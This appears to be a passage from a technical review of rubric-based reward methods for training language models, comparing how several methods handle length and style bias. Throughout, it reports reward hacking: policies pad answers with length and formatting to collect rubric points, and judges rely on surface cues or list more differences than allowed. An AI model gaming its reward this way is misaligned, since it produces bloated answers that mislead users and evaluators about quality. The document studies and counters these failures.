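A variant of FORK shows how much such instructions can change a win rate. Before training starts, a model compares an answer from the untrained model with one from a policy trained on ordinary rubrics, and writes criteria for precision based on the differences. The policy trained with this variant wrote answers averaging 6,748 characters. It won 20.7% of comparisons under the prompt that asks for conciseness and 88.6% under the prompt from Rezaei and colleagues. Ryu and colleagues didn't test OnlineRubrics under the second prompt, where its win rate might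 also have been far higher.

The variant also gives some indirect evidence about criteria written from answer pairs. When the researchers measured precision by asking the grader whether each sentence was necessary and correct, the answers averaged 4,312 characters. The criteria written from pairs limited length less than this general question did, even though they were specific to each prompt and one answer in each pair came from a policy known to write too much.

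### Missing penalties, addition and length

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that rubrics fail because they contain too few penalties. It is much easier to list facts that an answer should include than every way it could be misleading or bloated. One result in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* supports this view more than the paper emphasises. Adding a single criterion, which asked the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user, raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with criterion scores still added together. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them worked about equally well, raising it to 34.9. The paper doesn't count the new criterion as part of its method, because that criterion nearly duplicates the physicians' criteria used for evaluation.

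Ryu and colleagues had much less success with added criteria. They required every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct, but the win rate rose only from 3.1% to 4.3%. The wording may explain this. If all sixteen answers to a prompt contain some padding, they all fail the first requirement, and GRPO gets no training signal from a criterion on which the whole group ties. FORK's precision would still differ between an answer that is 40% padding and one that is 60% padding. Weight may also have mattered, since the successful criterion in the other study weighed between a fifth and a half as much as the entire original list.

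Criteria that ask for additions and a lack of penalties both contribute to the same incentive to add material, because extra material can earn points and rarely loses any. ProRubric with the added criterion reached 43.1, more than either remedy achieved alone. An extractor that wrote no style criteria would still leave this incentive in place if it mostly asked for more content.

The main evidence against length as a cause is the run with half the length limit, whose answers were 42% shorter but hardly more appropriate. They were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so a decision could easily be buried in them. In that study, every run that used a rubric score as the reward and averaged fewer than 5,000 characters per answer scored at least 48 for appropriateness. But a KL penalty kept these policies close to the untrained model, so shorter answers may not be the reason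 for the higher scores. Length isn't the whole explanation, because ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters and were more appropriate than the 6,800-character answers from the ordinary sum.

Two other studies show how strongly the reward determines length. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), answers shrank almost to nothing under plain GRPO, grew without limit under a rubric reward with no length penalty, and stayed stable when the researchers restored the penalty. Correctness did not improve in step with the growth. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), Qwen3-4B wrote much longer answers when trained without length control. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, with scores corrected for length, the study's length-controlled policy scored close to one trained on quality alone, while two competing methods of length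 control did worse. Training can evidently remove much of the extra length with little loss of quality, but the result depends on the method.

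## Experiments that try to keep style out of the criteria

FORK and ProRubric mainly change how an answer earns points from its criteria. Other researchers have tried to improve the criteria themselves, by changing how a model writes them or by testing them before use. Most of these methods are designed for a judge that picks the better of two answers, so their main results are percentages of correct verdicts. These percentages are only indirect evidence of how well the criteria would work as rewards. A pointless criterion about headings doesn't change a verdict that other criteria already settle, but in rubric training the policy still earns points for meeting it.

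### RightDiff: deciding which differences matter

RightDiff, the judge that Chen and colleagues trained, works through four stages in a single pass:

1. **Differences.** The judge lists up to six differences between the answers, with a short quotation from each answer, and labels every difference material or immaterial. A difference is material if it changes a conclusion, breaks a requirement in the request, adds or drops required content, or creates a safety problem.
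2. **Rubric.** The judge turns the material differences into two to five rules. Each rule must quote the words in the request that call for it.
3. **Grading.** The judge compares the answers on one rule at a time and names a winner or a tie.
4. **Decision.** The judge weighs these results by importance, without simply counting them, and picks an answer.

In the kettle example, the missing rinse would be a material difference, but the headings would not. Only the rinse could become a rule, so the plain answer would win.

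A much larger model (Qwen3.5-397B) creates the training examples by carrying out the four stages as separate tasks. It must list any difference in length or formatting, and must normally mark it as immaterial, so the examples teach the judge to notice style without basing its judgment on it. The larger model writes the rules without seeing the answers, so it can't write them to justify a preference it already has.

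The separation is only partial. The list includes the immaterial differences and quotations of up to twenty words from each answer, so the teacher could still write a rule about headings if it didn't follow its instructions. The finished judge always sees both answers. Chen and colleagues' ablation, which removes parts of the method in turn, doesn't include a version whose teacher saw the answers, so the effect of hiding them is unknown.

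### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

The judge first learns to imitate 50,000 of the teacher's examples, and then trains with GRPO on 5,000 difficult pairs. The reward in this second phase is

reward = verdict × match with the reference reasons

The reward is the product of two scores. The first is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For the second, another model compares the judge's differences and rules with a reference list of reasons, scores each match from 0 to 1, and divides the total by the number of reference reasons. With four reference reasons and match scores of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, the reward is 0.375 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. If only the verdict counted, all correct attempts in a group would get the same reward, and GRPO could not favour the ones with better reasons.

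Two further rules keep the judge from raising its match score too easily. A budget limits how many of its claims count, so claims beyond the limit don't raise the score. Each claim can also match only one reference reason, so a vague remark can't match several. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter judge, starting from the version that had only imitated the teacher.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Correct verdicts without matching reasons | Differences listed per pair |
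|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% | 3.2 |
| Verdict only | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% | 2.5 |
| Verdict and reasons added, not multiplied | 85.1% | 74.0% | 10.2% | 3.8 |
| No budget for claims | 85.8% | 75.2% | 6.8% | 8.1 |
| No one-to-one matching | 85.5% | 74.5% | 9.4% | 3.5 |
| Full method | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% | 3.3 |

Training on verdicts alone raised accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of preference judgements, but lowered it on RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is often the more polished one. The share of correct verdicts without matching reasons nearly doubled. These results would be expected if the judge had learned to use surface features that preferred answers usually have.

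Without the budget, the judge listed 8.1 differences per pair, although its instructions allow at most six. The incentive to list more reasons overrode this limit, much as policies pad their answers when most criteria are presence-based.

The fall from 21.6% to 5.1% needs caution because a language model wrote the reference reasons. Chen and colleagues call this evidence "human-verified", but the checks they describe are automatic. The teacher's verdict must agree with the preference label, and its quotations must appear in the answers. A judge that gives a valid reason missing from the list is counted as right for the wrong reason. The full method also trains the judge to match such lists, so part of the improvement may come from learning to give the teacher's reasons.

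A second test used pairs on which annotators had agreed, taken from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. The figure was 22.5% after training on verdicts alone and 4.6% with the full method, but another Qwen model wrote the reference reasons for this test too. The RM-Bench result avoids this problem because the benchmark's designers knew which answers were correct, and there the full method beat training on verdicts alone by 4.3 points.

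The HelpSteer3 test also included a model that was given the output format in a prompt but had no special training. Of its correct verdicts, 27.6% lacked matching reasons. It recovered only 42.1% of the reference reasons, while the full method recovered 79.6%. The extractor in OnlineRubrics also relies on a prompt alone, though its prompt and task are different.

### Does RightDiff resist length?

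Chen and colleagues also used RightDiff to choose the better answer in each pair, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these choices with DPO. They say that the resulting policy resists length shortcuts, while other policies' scores often drop noticeably under length control. Their AlpacaEval results give this claim little support.

| What chose the preferred answers | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Raw minus LC |
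|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.5% | 36.2% | −2.7 |
| ArmoRM | 37.6% | 38.1% | −0.5 |
| Skywork-RM | 44.8% | 41.5% | 3.3 |
| RubricRM (from OpenRubrics) | 47.0% | 41.3% | 5.7 |
| RightDiff, 4B | 45.8% | 41.6% | 4.2 |
| RightDiff, 8B | 47.1% | 42.5% | 4.6 |

The 8B version of RightDiff has the highest LC win rate, but its win rate falls 4.6 points under length control, the largest drop after RubricRM's. Skywork-RM, an ordinary reward model without criteria, drops 3.3 points, and the four remaining methods score higher with length control than without. Training with RightDiff raised the raw win rate by 13.6 points and the LC win rate by 6.3, so length control removes more than half of the raw gain. A policy can gain from length and still have the best LC win rate if its content also improves. RightDiff's lead in LC win rate is only about one point, close to the standard error that Zhao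 and colleagues reported for the same benchmark.

Results from other papers can't answer the question. The untrained policy is the same model that Rezaei and colleagues used, but its LC win rate is 36.2% here and 28.2% in their paper. Comparing the trained policies across the two papers would therefore mix the effects of training with those of a different evaluation.

### Rubrics on Trial: writing a good answer that breaks the criterion

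RightDiff relies on a model to recognise which differences matter. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) instead tests whether a criterion is necessary by writing the best possible answer that violates it. The method builds a rubric from the question alone, before policy training, so it has no real answer pairs from which to copy a stylistic feature such as a heading.

A model starts with an empty rubric and proposes one change at a time, either adding a criterion or splitting a broad one. It tests each proposed criterion with two pairs of answers, all of which must satisfy the rest of the rubric:

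| Pair | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Local edit | the best answer that meets the criterion | the smallest edit that breaks it |
| Alternative answer | the best answer that breaks the criterion | the smallest edit that meets it |

The model then compares the answers within each pair, in both orders, without seeing the criterion. The criterion enters the rubric only if the answer that meets it wins at least one comparison in each pair and never loses.

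The second pair guards against edits that damage an answer in ways that have little to do with the criterion. In the paper's example, a user asks which of 21, 27, 29 and 33 is prime, and the proposed criterion requires at least two separate steps of reasoning. The best answer that meets it factors three of the numbers and then explains why 29 is prime. Editing this answer to break the criterion removes the whole explanation and leaves only "Answer: (C)", so the original wins. The second pair starts from the alternative answer, which says in a single step that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Splitting this into two steps doesn't improve it, so the pair ties and the criterion fails.

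A criterion that requires headings in the kettle answer should fail the same way, because headings add little to three clear sentences. This depends on the model that compares the answers. The model is told that length and formatting are not benefits in themselves, but most of the judges in Soumik's tests preferred Markdown. If the comparing model has the same preference, it will choose the answer with headings in both pairs, and the criterion will pass.

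The paper also offers a mathematical argument for choosing criteria by comparing answers. It assumes that training produces a policy that always satisfies the rubric and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original policy. Consider the original policy's answers that satisfy the existing rubric. Let *p* be the share of these that also meet the new criterion, and Δ the average quality of those that meet it minus the average quality of those that don't. Adding the criterion then changes the trained policy's average quality by

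(1 − *p*) × Δ

If half the answers use headings, and quality averages 7 with headings and 5 without, the formula gives a gain of 0.5 × 2, or 1 point. It gives this gain even if headings are useless and just happen to appear in the more complete answers. In the idealised training, the policy's answers would become more complete as well as gaining headings. But a real policy can be rewarded for adding headings to an incomplete answer. The practical test is less vulnerable to this problem than the formula, because the two answers in a pair are nearly the same apart from the criterion.

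### Results on RM-Bench and in training

To test the effect of style, the researchers used the concise version of each correct answer in RM-Bench and varied the style of the wrong one. Accuracy generally fell when the wrong answer was longer or had Markdown formatting, most sharply on chat and safety questions. In both harder settings, the full method beat rubrics written in one step and a version without the alternative answers in all four subject areas.

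The table gives the accuracy across all nine combinations of style, including those in which style favours the correct answer.

| Method | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric written in one step | 63.0% | 79.6% | 65.4% | 86.1% |
| Local edits only | 63.9% | 85.3% | 68.5% | 88.0% |
| Alternative answers only | 65.0% | 87.6% | 69.0% | 87.2% |
| Both pairs | 68.0% | 91.3% | 69.7% | 89.6% |

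Adding the alternative answers to the local edits raised accuracy by 4.1 points in chat and 5.9 in mathematics. Style probably explains only part of this gain, because the alternative answers can also expose criteria that demand one method when another works just as well. Many mathematics problems have several valid solutions.

Another ablation kept the repeated proposals but had the model compare the rubrics themselves instead of answers. Average accuracy across nine test sets, four of them from RM-Bench, was 74.3%, compared with 79.2% for the full method. Models apparently judge a criterion better by seeing its effect on an answer than by reading it.

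The researchers then used the rubrics as rewards in GRPO training, with equal weights and GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. ChaseTail, the strongest competing method, refines rubrics by looking for differences between good answers, which is closer to what an extractor does. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which also has a style-controlled score.

| Rubrics used in training | AlpacaEval: raw | AlpacaEval: LC | Arena-Hard: raw | Arena-Hard: style-controlled |
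|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 29.1% | 51.9% | 53.4% |
| Written in one step | 35.5% | 31.9% | 54.1% | 55.2% |
| ChaseTail | 46.4% | 35.7% | 57.4% | 55.8% |
| Rubrics on Trial | 47.1% | 38.5% | 58.6% | 57.9% |

The two strongest methods had nearly the same raw win rate on AlpacaEval, but Rubrics on Trial led by 2.8 points with length control. On Arena-Hard, its lead grew from 1.2 to 2.1 points under style control. This is some evidence that testing criteria makes the policy depend less on style. The Arena-Hard lead also grew under style control for the other two policies, from 0.3 to 1.2 points for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and from 1.0 to 1.2 for Qwen3-4B. The AlpacaEval results were less consistent. Length control reduced the lead for the 3B policy from 1.6 to 1.1 points, and with Qwen3-4B the two methods had almost the same win rates with or without length control.

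Testing the criteria also didn't remove the incentive to write more. Rubrics on Trial raised the 7B policy's raw win rate by 19.3 points and its length-controlled win rate by 9.5. On HealthBench Hard, the same policy gained 5.4 points for completeness and only 0.5 for accuracy. A criterion that is useful by itself can still add to a long list that rewards answers for covering everything.

### Filtering criteria by people's choices

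OpenRubrics and CDRRM check rubrics against human preference labels, which record which of two answers people chose. They keep a rubric if a judge using it chooses the same answer.

In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that most examples in the OpenRubrics dataset had at least seven criteria. Deleting a few at random and retraining a reward model changed its accuracy by at most 0.42 percentage points. The filter can't remove these extra criteria because it checks the rubric as a whole, and a few good criteria may be enough to reach the expected verdict. Extra criteria matter more when a policy trains on the rubric, because each one can earn points.

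CDRRM adds a step before writing the criteria. A teacher model examines each answer on the dimensions that matter for the request, such as logic or safety, and backs every judgement with a quotation. It then turns the contrast between the preferred and rejected answers into a short rubric, which must pass the same kind of filter. On RM-Bench, a Qwen3-8B judge scored 74.7% without criteria, 75.0% with criteria from a generator trained on one-step rubrics, and 86.1% with CDRRM's. On this benchmark, rubrics therefore helped little unless the model had first examined the answers in detail.

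The 86.1% is an average of 90.4% on Easy comparisons, 86.8% on Normal and 81.1% on Hard. Style still affects the verdicts, though the 9-point gap between Easy and Hard is far smaller than the 42-point gap for Skywork's reward model in 2024. A judge may not need criteria to resist style, because BR-RM, which reasons in writing without a rubric, has a gap of under 16 points.

One of CDRRM's examples shows how a filter can let through a bad criterion. A user asks for an executive summary of a marketing company's website. The preferred answer is a short paragraph, and the rejected one has headings and lists but breaks off mid-sentence. CDRRM writes two rules: the summary must be complete, and it must not contain headings or bullet points that the user did not request. The paper presents both as successes. But the first rule is enough to identify the better answer, and the second would penalise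 a complete summary that used a few helpful bullet points. Banning headings and bullet points here is the same mistake as demanding headings without good reason. Because the verdict is correct, the filter does not reject the second rule.

### When the labels themselves favour style

A filter based on preference labels can catch a criterion that contradicts people's choices, but not one that repeats their biases. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues sampled, when only one of the two answers had a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Suppose an extractor writes "uses a list" as its only criterion for each of 200 such pairs. The criterion agrees with the label in 131 pairs, and the filter discards the other 69. A generator is then trained only on examples in which the list wins.

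The filter can also discard good criteria. If people chose an answer with a list and overlooked a factual error in the answer, a criterion that catches the error makes the other answer win. The rubric's verdict then disagrees with the human label, so the filter removes the rubric.

RightDiff also discards examples where the teacher's choice disagrees with the label, but the teacher isn't shown the label while it lists differences and writes rules. If people chose an answer only for its layout, the teacher should find no material reason to prefer it, and may well pick the other answer or choose at random. Many of these pairs would then drop out of the training data instead of producing a rule about layout. This fails if the teacher has the same bias as people and describes extra length as required content.

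### C2: letting the judge reject a rubric

In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) measured how much a poor rubric can mislead a judge. They had Qwen3-8B write several rubrics for each of 300 hard pairs from RM-Bench, and GPT-5 rated the rubrics' quality. A judge trained from the same Qwen model chose the correct answer in 61.0% of pairs without a rubric, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a poor one.

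Their method trains both the model that writes rubrics and the judge that uses them. For each training pair, the model writes sixteen rubrics, and the researchers calculate how each one changes the judge's margin:

margin = log P(preferred answer) − log P(other answer)

Suppose the judge gives the preferred answer a probability of 40% without a rubric, a margin of −0.41. A rubric that raises the probability to 60% is helpful because it makes the margin positive, and one that lowers it to 30% is misleading. A rubric that raises it to 48% is neither, because the judge would still choose the other answer. The rubric writer learns from the most helpful and the most misleading rubric for each pair of answers. The judge learns to label a rubric helpful or misleading before it decides, and if it labels the rubric misleading, it judges the pair again without it.

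C2 helps most when many rubrics are bad. When nine out of ten were bad, an ordinary judge's accuracy fell to 52%, while the C2 judge still reached 70%.

Kawabata and Sugawara also come close to counting unwarranted criteria. They labelled the errors in 80 rubrics from the original model and 80 from the trained one, without knowing which model had written each rubric.

| Error | Original model | Trained with C2 |
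|---|---|---|
| Only vague criteria | 33.8% | 5.0% |
| Irrelevant criteria | 26.3% | 12.5% |
| Missing an important requirement | 21.3% | 10.0% |
| Demands more than the request does | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| No error | 35.0% | 52.5% |

Training made the rubrics more specific and relevant, but the number that demanded something the user hadn't asked for rose from 10 to 15, an increase that could be due to chance. Kawabata and Sugawara attribute it to training the model to sharpen the distinction between the answers, and an extractor faces the same pressure. The categories don't separate style from substance, so an unwanted heading and an unwanted method would both count as excessive demands.

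The evidence that C2's policies resist length is better than the evidence for RightDiff's. Choosing training pairs with C2 instead of a judge without rubrics raised the Tulu 3 model's raw win rate by 5.2 points and its LC win rate by 6.0. For Qwen3-8B, the gains were 2.8 and 2.7 points, so the advantage remained after length control for both models. But C2 treats the preference label as the truth, so it is still vulnerable to biased labels. If a label favours a padded answer, a rubric that asks for thoroughness counts as helpful, and the judge learns to treat one that asks for concision as unreliable.

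### Open Rubric System: fixed principles

In *Open Rubric System*, a model follows a fixed document of principles, the meta-rubric, to write and weight the criteria for each pair of answers. The individual criteria do not come from preference labels. The paper warns that criteria derived directly from preferences can mix real standards with the tastes of particular annotators or models.

Human labels still influence the principles. The developers start with principles written by experts, let a model propose edits, and score each version by how often its verdicts agree with human labels on about 2,000 pairs. The editing model receives only this overall score, so it can't tailor a principle to a particular pair. But if annotators generally prefer lists, a principle such as "prefer well-organised answers" can raise the score and be kept. It would then affect every prompt, although a person could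 find and delete it more easily than thousands of separate criteria.

The method also changes the scoring by having the judge compare the first answer with the second on each criterion, from −2 (much worse) to +2 (much better), and averaging these ratings by weight. In the kettle example, suppose the plain answer gets +2 for mentioning the rinse and −1 for having no headings, and ties on the other criteria. Its score is (3 × 2 − 4 × 1) ÷ 17, or +0.12, so it wins, whereas it lost under yes-or-no grading with the same weights. The scale lets the judge treat a difference in style as small but doesn't require it to. If the judge rates the missing headings at −2, the score becomes −0.12 and the polished answer wins again.

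### Style that the user wanted

A method that excludes too much style from the criteria also gives the policy a wrong incentive. In the comparison of five phones on six features, a table helps the reader even though the user didn't request one. RightDiff would normally treat the table as immaterial, since its instructions make an exception only if the request explicitly asks for a format or the content is otherwise identical. It could treat kind wording for a frightened patient the same way. Rubrics on Trial has no such restriction. It would write the best answer without a table, add the table with as few other changes as possible, and keep the criterion if the comparing model found the result more useful.

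Explicit requests, such as a word limit or a required format, are easier to protect. *Open Rubric System* can check them with a program, separately from the comparison of the answers. The table compares where the methods intervene, what they measure and what they might wrongly remove.

| Method | Where it acts | Closest measure of bad criteria | Risk to style that the user wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
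| RightDiff | extractor and judge | correct verdicts without matching reasons | ignores useful style that the request doesn't mention |
| Rubrics on Trial | selection of criteria before training | accuracy when style favours the wrong answer | drops it if the comparing model sees no benefit |
| OpenRubrics | training data for the extractor | agreement with preference labels | drops it where annotators chose the other answer |
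| CDRRM | extractor and its training data | accuracy on RM-Bench Hard | may ban formatting outright |
| C2 | extractor and judge | blind audit of errors in rubrics | may reject a sound rubric if the labels oppose that style |
| Open Rubric System | extractor's instructions and scoring | agreement with preference labels | a general principle against formatting affects every prompt |

None of these measures counts unwarranted style criteria directly. RightDiff's format would make such a count fairly easy, because each rule names the difference it came from and quotes the part of the request that supports it. People could read a sample of the rules and mark those that reward style without a good reason. They would also need to mark the useful differences in style that never became rules, since a method could otherwise score perfectly by ignoring style.
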